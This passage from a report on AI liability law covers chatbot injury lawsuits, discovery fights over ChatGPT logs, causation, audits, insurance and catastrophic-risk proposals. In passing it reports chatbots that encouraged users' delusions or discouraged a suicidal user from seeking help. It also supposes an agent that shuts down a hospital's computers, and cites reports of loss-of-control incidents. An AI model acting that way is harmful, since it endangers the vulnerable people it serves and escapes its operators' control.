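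The Los Angeles case shows that jurors will hold a technology company liable for features such as endless scrolling, separately from what users post. That helps the families suing OpenAI, who also complain of features meant to keep people engaged. But the Los Angeles judge had dismissed the strict product liability claims years earlier and let only the negligence claims proceed, so the verdict doesn't show that software counts as a product. The verdict also isn't a precedent, and higher courts can overturn it.

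Chatbots also differ from social media in ways that help both plaintiffs and developers. Section 230 is a weaker defence for OpenAI than for Meta, because Meta can say that other people wrote the posts, while OpenAI's model wrote the replies. But a jury has to read the conversation to judge most complaints about a chatbot, whereas it can consider endless scrolling without reading any posts. This makes it easier for a chatbot developer to argue that the suit is really about speech.

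Courts have also disagreed about who can sue. In February a federal judge let a Kentucky school district take its claims over students' mental health to trial. In November a California appeals court refused to revive similar negligence and nuisance claims by four districts, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. A school that pays for extra counselling because of chatbots would face the same uncertainty about whether it can sue.

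### Settlements and arbitration

A company facing many similar suits has a reason to settle one for more than it is worth to avoid a bad ruling. If OpenAI expected that losing one appeal would raise the cost of each of the other 32 San Francisco suits by $1 million, it would gain by paying up to $32 million extra to settle the first case before the appeal. The family might sensibly accept, since it would be paid sooner and avoid a painful trial. But other families would get no ruling to rely on, and the company's internal documents would usually stay secret.

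Arbitration can keep a dispute out of court. Many companies' terms require customers to take complaints to a private arbitrator, with no jury and usually no public record. In September 2025, a mother told a US Senate hearing that Character Technologies had forced her into arbitration under terms her son had supposedly accepted at 15. She said those terms limited the company's liability to $100.

These clauses have limits. Minors can generally cancel contracts, though courts disagree about how this applies to online terms. The widow in the Florida State University case is suing over her husband's death, and the gunman's agreement with OpenAI probably doesn't bind her. State attorneys general never agreed to the terms either, so their suits are a more dependable way to get a public ruling. Judges sometimes refuse to enforce a clause even against customers. In September 2026, one declined to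 send ChatGPT users' antitrust claims against Microsoft to arbitration, though he threw out the proposed class's antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

### Product changes that followed the suits

Both companies changed their products after families sued. The table lists the main changes, with other pressures that could also explain them.

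| Change | Earlier lawsuit | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI announces suicide-prevention resources, October 2024 | Garcia sued the same day | The company must have prepared them before the suit |
| OpenAI introduces parental controls, September 2025 | The Raines sued in August | Press coverage, a federal inquiry into companion chatbots, and work already under way |
| Character.AI bars under-18s from open-ended chat, November 2025 | *Garcia* and several later suits | The same inquiry and proposed laws on children's use of chatbots |
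| OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT, February 2026 | Several suits blaming that model | Newer models had replaced it for most users |

Character.AI's age limit is the most persuasive example, because it lost the company users and directly addressed the families' complaints. But the suits came alongside news stories, official inquiries and draft laws, many of which drew on the same deaths. The researchers who retested face recognition software could compare the companies in the first audit with two that it had left out. The chatbot suits offer no similar comparison, because the best-known chatbot companies all faced much the same publicity. Internal emails might show which pressure mattered most, but because of the *Garcia* settlement, Character Technologies will probably never have to produce them at a trial.

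## Proving a case with audits, company records and expert evidence

A family that takes an AI company to trial has to prove what the company knew, what its chatbot wrote and that those messages caused the injury. The company holds most of the evidence, and some of it may be gone by the time anybody sues. Audits and published flaw reports can supply some of the missing evidence, because they exist before the lawsuit and people outside the company have copies.

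### What an audit can prove

Outside tests are most useful in court as evidence that a company knew or should have known of a danger. Suppose a study published before the methotrexate chatbot's release had shown that chatbots often confuse weekly and daily doses. The man with arthritis could use it to argue that the risk was foreseeable and that a careful developer would have tested for it. The pharmacist's message is stronger evidence because it gave both companies a specific warning three months before the man took the drug. The January spreadsheet proves that the developer's staff knew even earlier.

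The jury could see her message even if her test was poor. American courts generally exclude out-of-court statements offered as proof of what they assert, but a lawyer can still use one to show that the company received a warning. To prove that the chatbot gave a daily schedule in 6 of 50 attempts, the man's lawyer would normally have to call her as a witness or hire an expert to repeat the test. A federal judge would first check that the expert's method was reliable, which is much easier if the expert recorded the exact questions and the model version.

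Proof that a company knew of a danger can also raise the damages. In California, a jury can award punitive damages if there is clear and convincing evidence that a company consciously disregarded people's safety. National Law Review expects the families suing over ChatGPT to demand OpenAI's internal safety evaluations and red-teaming records, and to argue that the danger was foreseeable and documented.

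If the developer relied on a clean audit from March, the man's lawyer would point out that he used a different version of the system in June. The lawyer could also ask whether the auditor had tested it on any medication questions.

### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

Discovery is stronger than most voluntary access because a judge can punish a company that refuses to cooperate. An example involving AI is *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, in which the Times and other publishers accuse OpenAI of copying their articles to train ChatGPT, which they say repeats the text to users. Although this is a copyright case, the same discovery rules apply to injury claims in federal court.

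The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often ordinary users receive their text. Their own tests couldn't show this. OpenAI said the Times had needed tens of thousands of attempts to produce its examples. In July 2025 the publishers asked for 120 million of the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI held. OpenAI offered 20 million, with identifying details removed, and the publishers accepted that as a starting point.

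Sample size matters because conversations that repeat an article may be rare. If one in a million does, a sample of 20 million conversations would contain about 20, and chance alone could make the estimated rate about 44% too high or too low. With 120 million conversations, that margin would fall to about 18%.

In October, OpenAI proposed to search the 20 million conversations itself and hand over only those that involved the publishers' work. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence disputes in the case, ordered it to hand over all 20 million. Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). Conversations that contain none of the publishers' text are relevant too, because they may support OpenAI's defence that its copying was fair use. The publishers would also have had no way to check what OpenAI missed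 if it had done the search itself.

Both judges thought users had enough privacy protection because the sample was a tiny fraction of the logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted how the publishers' side could use the material. Stein added that users had given OpenAI their conversations voluntarily, unlike the people whom investigators had secretly wiretapped in an earlier case. Belanger (2026), in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*, reports that the publishers' side can search the logs but can't copy or print irrelevant conversations. Access to the training data was more restricted, and the publishers' lawyers and experts had to search it on OpenAI's laptops in a room in San Francisco.

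OpenAI delivered the logs in December 2025 after an AI tool had made 19 billion redactions, an average of about 950 per conversation. Wang called the data "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January. In March she ordered it to produce parts of its president's journal and 88 million more logs from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). She also found that OpenAI had not properly prepared the employee it chose to testify on its behalf, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright cases.

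When that employee testified again in April, the publishers concluded that OpenAI had been able to search its logs and training data all along. In July, they asked the court to punish the company, accusing it of misleading the court about this for two years (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million logs and to find that ChatGPT repeated their work systematically. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). It said it had spent millions of dollars on discovery. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion.

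The publishers sued in December 2023 and waited more than two years for a usable sample of logs, while METR's team received most of its transcripts from OpenAI within three weeks of its first visit. A company can't simply refuse a court order, but voluntary access can be much faster if the company wants to cooperate.

### Evidence that changes or disappears

An American company must keep relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. The publishers allege that after they sued, OpenAI deleted billions of conversations and made tens of billions more unsearchable by compressing them. In May 2025 Wang ordered the company to keep all the logs it would otherwise delete. OpenAI publicly objected that this invaded users' privacy, since many had chosen to delete their chats. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District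 Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended the continuing duty in October, with the agreement of both sides.

According to the news plaintiffs, OpenAI kept deleting logs despite the order and had to replace more than a million conversations chosen for the sample. It replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. Replacements do no harm if they resemble the missing conversations, but the plaintiffs say these replacements left the sample with too few conversations in which ChatGPT had searched the web.

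If a company carelessly loses electronic records, the federal rules let a judge order measures to make up for the loss. The judge can only tell the jury to assume the records were unfavourable if the company meant to keep them from the other side. These rules may not help the man in the methotrexate example. If the deployer routinely deletes chats after 30 days and he first complains in September, his June conversation will be gone, and the deployer may have broken no rule. A copy of the chat on his phone would then be his best evidence.

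Developers also change and withdraw models before trial. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, while several families were suing over it. A company can keep a copy of a model it has withdrawn, so claimants should ask for one early. They also need the hidden instructions, filters and memory features used with the model, because the weights alone won't reproduce the product. Anthropic promised in 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but a claimant would still need permission or a court order to use them.

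Even the right version of a chatbot may give different answers to the same question. If it gives the wrong dosing schedule in 12% of attempts, an expert who asks ten times has a 28% chance of seeing only correct answers. The developer's expert could honestly report that the fault did not occur. Both experts should repeat the question hundreds of times and report the error rate. The man's own chat log, if it survives, proves which answer he received, so the repeated tests only have to show whether that answer was rare.

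### Secret findings and expensive experts

Evidence that a company produces in one case may be of no use to anyone else if it is redacted. The publishers' most important evidence is the April testimony of OpenAI's employee, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that it was largely redacted in public court documents. The public version of the publishers' motion also leaves out some figures for how many conversations OpenAI deleted. Similar redactions would keep evidence of a safety fault from a doctor or regulator who could act on it.

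Courts can loosen protective orders so that people with similar claims can share evidence, and sharing is easier in the 33 San Francisco suits because one judge is in charge of them. A few states go further. Florida, for example, forbids its courts to issue orders that conceal a public hazard. Under such laws, judges must still decide whether a chatbot's fault is a hazard and whether a particular document is a trade secret.

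Experts can cost more than a claim is worth. Lawyers for injured people usually advance the expenses and take a share of the award, often about a third. If the man with arthritis could win $100,000, his lawyer would earn about $33,000 and couldn't sensibly risk $150,000 on specialists to test a model and explain it to a jury. A claimant can't count on free computing from the developer, which METR's team had for the Hugging Face investigation. Families with related suits can share the expense, but someone with an unusual injury has nobody to share it with. Split across the 33 cases, $1.65 million of expert work would come to $50,000 each.

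### Whether a chatbot caused a suicide

If a family sues over the suicide of a man who had been talking to a chatbot, they have to prove that he would probably have lived if the chatbot had written something else. Complete logs show what it wrote to him, but they don't prove this.

The comparison depends on what the family says the company did wrong. If they argue that it should never have let a 14-year-old use the app, the jury has to imagine his life without it. If they argue that the chatbot should have ended one conversation and alerted a parent, the jury has to imagine only that change. Carelessness may be easier to prove with the second argument, but it may be harder to show that it caused the death, because he would still have had months of earlier conversations and could have opened another chatbot.

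Psychiatrists can reconstruct the user's history from medical records, messages and interviews. They would look for earlier suicide attempts, illness, bullying or a recent loss, and check whether he was already planning suicide when he first raised it with the chatbot. A log in which he says he wants to tell his mother and the chatbot discourages him is strong evidence, because a different answer at that moment might have brought help. An expert can also put the same messages to the preserved model with a safeguard added and see how its answers change, but nobody can test how he would have responded to them.

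A suicide usually has several contributing causes. Statistics could help to separate the chatbot's effect from the others, but they have limits. Suppose that a certain kind of chatbot conversation multiplies the risk of suicide by *R* among vulnerable teenagers. Among those who had such conversations and died, the share who would otherwise have lived is roughly

(*R* − 1) / *R*

If *R* is 1.5, the share is one third. A family relying on that figure alone would lose, because it implies that the chatbot probably did not cause their son's death. So would every other family, and the company would pay nothing even though its product had caused a third of the deaths. The share exceeds one half only when *R* is above 2. Nobody appears to have a reliable estimate of *R* for any chatbot, so families must rely mainly on evidence about the individual.

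The number of deaths among a chatbot's users does not show whether the chatbot caused any of them. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If 100 million Americans used a chatbot that had no effect on suicide, roughly 14,000 of them would still die by suicide each year, and many would have talked to it about their troubles.

Some American courts deal with this problem in medical cases by compensating patients for a lost chance. If a doctor's delay cuts a patient's chance of survival from 40% to 10%, these courts award 30% of the damages. Courts have mostly confined this rule to medicine. Applying it to chatbots would let families recover some damages without proving that a safeguard would probably have worked, but juries would need probabilities that experts can't yet supply.

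The company can also argue that the death was the person's own act. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate choice that broke the link between the defendant's carelessness and the death. They made exceptions when the defendant had caused a mental state in which the person couldn't resist the impulse, or had a duty to prevent the suicide, as a psychiatric hospital does. Many courts now also ask whether the suicide was foreseeable. The 377 messages that OpenAI's software flagged in Adam Raine's case could be important evidence on that question. The company's argument is also weaker when the person was a child, or an adult whose delusions the chatbot had encouraged.

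### When someone else has altered the model

Causation is harder to trace when a developer publishes a model's weights. Suppose a hobbyist downloads a model and retrains it to refuse fewer requests, and a small company then uses the altered version in a health app. If the app recommends a dangerous dose to a patient, the developer will blame the retraining.

An expert can test whether errors came from the original model or from retraining by putting the same 400 medication questions to both versions. If both versions make only the same three dosing errors, the fault almost certainly came from the original. If the altered version makes those three plus 57 more, retraining introduced the 57. A patient harmed by one of those 57 would have a weak case against the original model's developer.

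The developer may still be liable if it could foresee the alteration. Product liability law generally protects a manufacturer when somebody has substantially changed its product, but some courts make an exception for changes the manufacturer should have expected. The studies that Casper and colleagues cite, in which a few harmful examples undid a model's safety training, would help a claimant argue that the developer should have expected the alteration. The developer could reply that nobody knows how to prevent retraining once weights are published. The jury would then have to decide whether publishing the weights was itself careless.

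A case about an altered model with published weights may have worse records than one about a hosted chatbot, because someone who runs the model on a home computer may keep no logs and use a false name. But anyone who saved a copy of the original weights can test them for evidence years later without the developer's permission.

### Why companies may write less down

A company that writes down its risks gives future claimants evidence. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.9 billion to six people burned in a car fire. Their lawyers had a 1973 memo in which an engineer estimated that deaths in fuel fires cost the company $2.40 per car. The trial judge cut the total to about $1.2 billion. Learned Hand's formula for negligence requires this kind of arithmetic, but jurors may punish a company that has put it in writing.

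A cautious lawyer might tell a developer's engineers to discuss dosing errors by phone, or to send test results to the legal department. Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications made to get legal advice, and a related rule protects documents prepared because of an expected lawsuit. If engineers follow the lawyer's instructions, the people who could fix a fault may never see a proper record of it.

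Privilege covers what the engineer told the lawyer but not the underlying facts, so she would still have to answer truthfully if asked under oath how many wrong doses she saw. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, although a law firm had commissioned it, because the bank would have needed a similar report anyway. A company can also lose privilege by arguing that it acted in good faith. In the publishers' and authors' litigation, Wang held that OpenAI had lost privilege this way when it gave reasons for deleting two collections of books, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025). She did not accept that the lawyers' communications had furthered a crime or fraud.

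Having no records is risky too. A developer accused of carelessness needs to show what it tested and why it considered the results acceptable, and National Law Review advises companies that documented, repeated safety testing will put them in a much better position. Careful developers therefore have a good reason to keep records, though records do little to help a developer that found a serious fault and decided not to fix it.

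### Protecting honest records

American law already removes part of this disincentive. Under the federal rules of evidence, a claimant generally can't use a repair made after an injury to prove that the earlier product was defective. Without that rule, a developer might hesitate to add a dosing filter while a patient was suing it. But many courts don't extend this protection to the internal investigation that led to the repair.

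A broader model exists in American medicine, where a federal law has since 2005 let hospitals report errors to approved safety organisations without having to disclose those reports to claimants. Claimants can still obtain the patient's ordinary medical records. An equivalent rule for AI could protect a developer's report to a regulator about the dosing fault while leaving the January spreadsheet open to discovery. The rule would need to define safety reports carefully, because developers could otherwise use the label to withhold embarrassing documents.

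Lawmakers could also require companies to keep records. The most useful requirement would cover each released version of a model, its hidden instructions and its safety test results. Keeping every conversation for years would help more claimants, but it would expose users' private information to thieves and to lawyers in other people's cases. As a compromise, lawmakers could require companies to keep only conversations that a user has complained about or that the company's own software has flagged as dangerous. SB 53 requires companies to keep unredacted versions of their published safety documents for five years, but this rule doesn't cover models or conversations.

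### Legal protection for certified companies

California considered a much larger incentive in 2025. The first draft of SB 813 would have let private organisations approved by the state's attorney general certify AI models and applications. If a certified system caused injury or property damage, the company could have defeated any resulting claim unless its misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) notes that the bill's sponsor, a group called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

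The committee's staff objected that certification would shield careless firms. They imagined a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The family could sue neither the company nor the developer. Companies would also have a reason not to investigate a certified product, since what they learned might make later harm look intentional. Certifiers competing for customers would be tempted to lower their standards, and the bill's worst penalty for a bad certifier was the loss of its status.

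Supporters replied that AI changes too quickly for ordinary agencies to regulate, and that independent experts could set stricter standards and keep them up to date. Because certification was voluntary, legal protection would give developers a reason to seek it. The reply has some merit. In the earlier example, the threat of lawsuits alone gave the company too little reason to buy its $2 million safeguard, and a strict certifier could require it. But immunity would reduce the company's expected liability to zero, so if the certifier overlooked the safeguard, negligence law would give the company no reason to install it.

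Lawmakers weakened the protection in stages.

| Version of SB 813 | Effect of certification or an audit on an injury claim |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Defeats the claim unless the misconduct was intentional |
| May 2025 | Court presumes the developer took care, unless there is evidence to the contrary |
| Enacted September 2026 | The audit is relevant but doesn't decide the case |

The May version would have changed less than it seems to. A claimant alleging negligence already has to prove that the developer was careless, and a document like the January spreadsheet would probably have been enough to overcome the presumption. The May version would have hurt claimants who couldn't get such a document.

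The final law tells a state agency to set up a system for approving "independent verification organizations" by January 2028, but it doesn't require anyone to have an audit. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that AI caused harm. This is sensible because a developer can tell the jury about a good audit, and the claimant can still show that the auditor tested the wrong thing.

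An Illinois bill, SB 3444, offered protection on easier terms. A frontier developer would not have been liable for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not acted intentionally or recklessly (PPC Land). It would not have needed to pass an audit. OpenAI supported the bill as a way to reduce serious risks while keeping the technology available. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and Weil told Munis that it gave near-total protection in return for a very weak requirement. His criticism is hard to answer, because the bill would have removed liability for ordinary carelessness where the harm was greatest. Illinois has since enacted its audit law through a different bill.

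### Whether auditors can be sued

Who can win a lawsuit over a bad AI audit depends on the kind of loss. The developer that hired the auditor can sue for breach of contract or negligence. Investors and customers who lose money find it much harder to win. Since a New York ruling in 1931, American courts have worried that a careless accountant could owe unlimited sums to strangers. California's Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that an auditor generally owes a duty of care only to its client. But people whom the auditor meant to influence can sue over careless misstatements, and auditors are always liable for fraud.

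People with physical injuries have a better chance of holding an auditor liable. In 1969 a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. In 2021 a Paris appeals court found that the German certifier TÜV Rheinland had been negligent in approving the quality controls of a company that made faulty breast implants. A patient injured by a dosing fault in a health chatbot could make a similar argument if he had relied on the chatbot's safety certificate. He would have to prove that a competent audit would have found the fault and that somebody would then have fixed it or warned him. No court appears to have held an AI safety auditor liable yet.

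The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations argued that auditors should be legally accountable for misconduct and negligence, in a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The letter opposed a separate bill to register AI auditors. SB 813 lets the state suspend or remove an approved organisation for conflicts of interest, false statements or poor documentation, but it does not create a right to sue auditors or protect them from lawsuits.

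Unlimited liability could end independent auditing. A nonprofit that spends a few million dollars a year couldn't pay a $1 billion judgment, so it might avoid the riskiest models or hedge every finding. It could ask the developer to cover its losses, but that would make it more dependent on the company it was checking. Brundage and colleagues propose protecting good-faith auditors who follow established best practices, without leaving a gap in liability. One way to do this would be to cap an auditor's liability at several times the audit fee, with no cap for fraud or recklessness. Auditors would still have a reason to be careful, and the developer would be responsible for most of the harm.

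## Harms that lawsuits reach too late or cannot compensate

A defendant that couldn't pay the damages a court might award is judgment-proof, and the threat of a lawsuit deters it less than it should. The usual example is an uninsured driver with no savings, but even the richest AI developer couldn't pay for a large enough disaster.

### The most a developer can lose

Suppose a developer worth $500 billion is about to release a model that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. But the company can lose at most $500 billion, so its expected liability is one ten-thousandth of that, or $50 million. Other people bear the remaining $950 million of expected harm.

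This changes which precautions a company has a financial reason to take. If $200 million of extra testing would halve the risk, it would reduce the expected harm to the public by $500 million, and a company that skipped it would be negligent under the Hand formula. But the testing would reduce the company's expected liability by only $25 million. If the possible harm were $20 trillion, the benefit to the public would double, but the company would still save only $25 million.

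Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they invested, but generally not their homes or savings. The developer's $500 billion market value overstates what victims could collect, because much of it reflects investors' hope of future profits, which a disaster would destroy. In bankruptcy, lenders with a claim on the company's data centres would be paid first, and injured people would share what was left. The American asbestos maker Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and the trust that took over its liabilities later cut payments to about 5% of each claim's value.

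If a catastrophe killed everyone or left no working courts, nobody could sue, so the expected liability for it is zero. Executives would still have personal reasons to avoid such a catastrophe, but the law would not add to them. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large to compensate. People who think such disasters are very unlikely will disagree that they account for most of it, but a chance of 1 in 10,000 was enough to produce the gap in the example above.

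### Small losses, foreign victims and slow courts

Developers can also avoid paying compensation they could easily afford. If a chatbot's mistake about a bank fee costs 50 million people $4 each, the total is $200 million, but no one is likely to hire a lawyer to recover $4. A class action lets many people sue together if a judge finds that their claims have enough in common. That is hard to show when every user had a different conversation, and many users have agreed to arbitrate disputes instead of suing. State attorneys general can bring some of these cases. Other losses have no obvious claimant. If AI-written reviews make all online reviews less reliable, each shopper suffers a small loss that is impossible to measure.

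People injured abroad may struggle to get their cases heard in American courts. After a gas leak at an American-controlled plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, a US court sent the victims' claims to India. The parent company, Union Carbide, settled in 1989 for $470 million, less than $1,000 for each of the more than 500,000 people who eventually received compensation. Americans harmed by a foreign developer may win in an American court but find that the company has no assets in the country to seize.

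Delay weakens deterrence in all these cases. Sewell Setzer's mother settled with Character Technologies 23 months after his death, without a trial. If a judgment takes four years, a developer that releases a model every four months will have released about twelve more before it learns how much it owes for the first. Delay also saves the developer money, because if it earns 10% a year on its investments, it can set aside $68 million today to pay a $100 million judgment in four years. Courts can add interest to an award, but they can't recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded its weights.

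### Making smaller accidents carry the larger risk

Weil's answer to the judgment-proof problem is to collect the money early. When a developer's conduct causes a smaller accident that it can pay for, he would have the court add punitive damages for the uninsurable catastrophe that the same conduct risked. In its simplest form the calculation is

*D* = *N* / *k*

Here *N* is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, *k* is the expected number of smaller, compensable incidents from the same conduct, and *D* is the punitive award in each incident. If *N* is $1 billion, about the size of the gap in the example, and *k* is 0.1, the award is $10 billion. The developer then has a one in ten chance of paying $10 billion, an expected cost of $1 billion. If the $200 million of testing would halve both kinds of risk, it would now save the developer $500 million in expected punitive damages, so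 the developer would pay for it.

A developer might instead find a cheap way to prevent the small accidents while leaving the large risk alone. Weil concedes this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and replies that the award should depend heavily on how closely the two risks move together. For example, if the most cost-effective fix cut small incidents by 50% but the catastrophic risk by only 5%, a court might reduce the award from $10 billion to $1 billion. That gives companies less reason to buy cosmetic fixes, but it also means they face no financial penalty for most of the catastrophic risk.

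The US Constitution is a serious obstacle to large punitive awards. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would satisfy due process. Suppose that in the smaller accident, an agent shuts down a hospital's computers and does $20 million of damage. A punitive award of nine times that amount would be $180 million. If the developer had a one in ten chance of paying it, the expected cost would be $18 million, less than 2% of the $1 billion that Weil's formula is meant to recover.

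There is a legal argument for larger punitive awards. In 1993 the Court upheld a $10 million punitive award in a case with only $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. But in 2007 it ruled that juries may not punish a company directly for harming people outside the case. Cato Institute's *Philip Morris v. Williams* describes a brief in that dispute by the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who argued that damages equal to the harm generally give large and small companies enough reason to take care. Their reasoning assumes that the company can pay, which is not true here. Rhee notes in *A financial economic theory of punitive damages* that the Court's main worry in a later case was rare, enormous, unpredictable awards, and a $10 billion award over a $20 million accident would look like one.

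Weil accepts that present law "greatly limits the availability of punitive damages" and wants to change it. He says most objections come from people who doubt the catastrophic risk or the proposal's political feasibility, not from people who accept the risk but dispute the remedy. Legislators could drop the usual requirement of malice or recklessness, and a published formula would give companies fair warning. But legislators couldn't override the constitutional limit on punitive damages, so the proposal depends on judges applying that limit to count the potential harm from a catastrophe that did not happen.

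Another problem is that the award depends on an uncertain estimate of the chance of catastrophe. If reasonable estimates ran from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the award in the example would run from about $1 billion to $100 billion. Weil replies in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* that no single figure has to be correct. Jurors, with help from experts, would choose from the range of estimates that a reasonable person with the developer's information could have reached. This is a workable legal test, but a jury's choice within that range could decide whether a company survives. Regulators would have to make similar guesses to decide how much caution to demand, though they could revise theirs before anyone had to pay.

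The formula also works only if smaller incidents happen first. If the expected number is only 0.001, each award has to be $1 trillion, which is more than the developer is worth, so the developer is again judgment-proof. A model that behaved well until it could do great damage would leave no smaller cases to bring. Weil acknowledges that liability after the fact has limits and would add compulsory insurance. Early incidents do appear to be common for at least one kind of danger. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports that AI companies were investigating thousands of cyberattacks and similar losses of control. If the expected number is 1,000, each award is $1 million, an amount that courts routinely grant. But many of those incidents did little damage, and a claimant without a compensable loss has no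 case in which a judge could award punitive damages.

### Compulsory insurance, and insurers who are leaving

Many countries require drivers to carry insurance so that victims get paid even if the driver at fault can't afford to pay them. Lawmakers could require the same of AI developers. An insurer that expected to pay for accidents would have a reason to inspect a model before covering it and to charge careless companies more. In Weil's version, the required cover grows with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to an announcement of his talk (Harvard College, 2026).

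Insurance cover adds little unless it is large compared with the company's own assets. For a start-up worth $200 million whose model could do $5 billion of damage, a $5 billion policy would make full compensation possible. For the $500 billion developer, a $50 billion policy would raise the total available to victims by a tenth, leaving them $9.45 trillion short.

Insurers aren't offering anything near $50 billion. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank paper, reports that OpenAI had secured cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Sellers's *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors a catastrophe could exceed insurers' capacity, and that its insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

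Part of the reason is that AI losses may happen at the same time. A company that insures 10,000 houses in different towns expects a few fires a year. If it insures 10,000 businesses that all use the same model, one fault could lead to 10,000 claims in a week.

Insurers are also excluding AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026, many using standard wording that became available in January, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of requests by April. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Read literally, this would let it refuse a claim merely because the claimant had mentioned AI. Some filings are precautionary; AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to use its exclusion. Cover for bodily injury and property damage from AI defects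 remains available for now.

Insurance exclusions matter most to the victims of small deployers. If the company behind the methotrexate chatbot had no cover for the claim and $300,000 in the bank, the injured man could collect at most $300,000 from it. The company could also recover little from its supplier. OpenAI's standard business terms cap most of its liability to a customer at the amount the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Under that cap, a health app that had paid $60,000 could recover at most $60,000, even if a fault in the model cost it $2 million. The injured man could still sue the developer directly.

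The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think these worries will prove exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and specialist coverage is growing. CSIS reports that the new specialist insurers offer coverage limits of up to $50 million per customer, and that one of them requires companies to pass quarterly tests run by outsiders. Those limits could be enough for many companies that deploy AI, but not for a frontier developer.

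A bigger AI insurance market would not necessarily make AI safer. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff studied cyber insurance and found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to make customers improve their security. Compulsory AI insurance would need insurers that can inspect models, incident records good enough to set prices, and limits on what a policy may exclude. CSIS recommends that licensed outside verifiers supply the inspections, but Fathom, the would-be certifier behind California's SB 813, sponsored the research, so the recommendation warrants some caution. If no insurer would sell the required cover, the requirement would amount to a ban decided by insurers instead of lawmakers.

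### The nuclear bargain

American nuclear power faced this problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover a major reactor accident. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which it has since revised several times. Each reactor's owner now carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, bringing the total to about $16 billion. The law caps liability there and leaves Congress to decide on any further compensation. In return for the cap, owners give up most of their defences after a serious accident, so victims don't have to prove carelessness.

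Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, modeled on the nuclear industry's. CSIS describes an industry proposal with about $500 million of private cover and a shared pool in the low tens of billions. If four developers funded a $20 billion pool equally, each would owe up to $5 billion for another's accident. That would give them a strong reason to watch one another, stronger than reactor owners have, because the nuclear pool is shared across more than 90 reactors.

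Pooled cover would pay the victims of a $15 billion disaster quickly and with little argument over fault. But a cap on liability can weaken deterrence of larger disasters. In the $10 trillion example, if a developer owed at most its $500 million of cover and its $5 billion share, its expected liability would fall from $50 million to $550,000. A low cap is workable for nuclear power because a federal regulator licenses every reactor and can shut it down.

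The trigger for payment would also be harder to define for AI than for nuclear power, where it is clear which reactor has failed. A faulty model might cause losses in thousands of businesses in several countries, some of which had altered it. A pool for AI would need a clear rule for deciding which losses belong to one event and which developer's model caused them. It would also need a regulator with real power over safety, or the liability cap would mainly benefit developers.

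### The suit to stop more capable models

A court can in principle forbid conduct in advance if nobody could pay for the harm afterwards. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court for such an order against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The order would bar the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on the day of filing, and would stop AI systems from conducting or directing research into more capable AI on their own (Hetzscholdt, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, 2026). The nonprofits are not asking for compensation.

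The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices, and argues that the companies are creating a public nuisance. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

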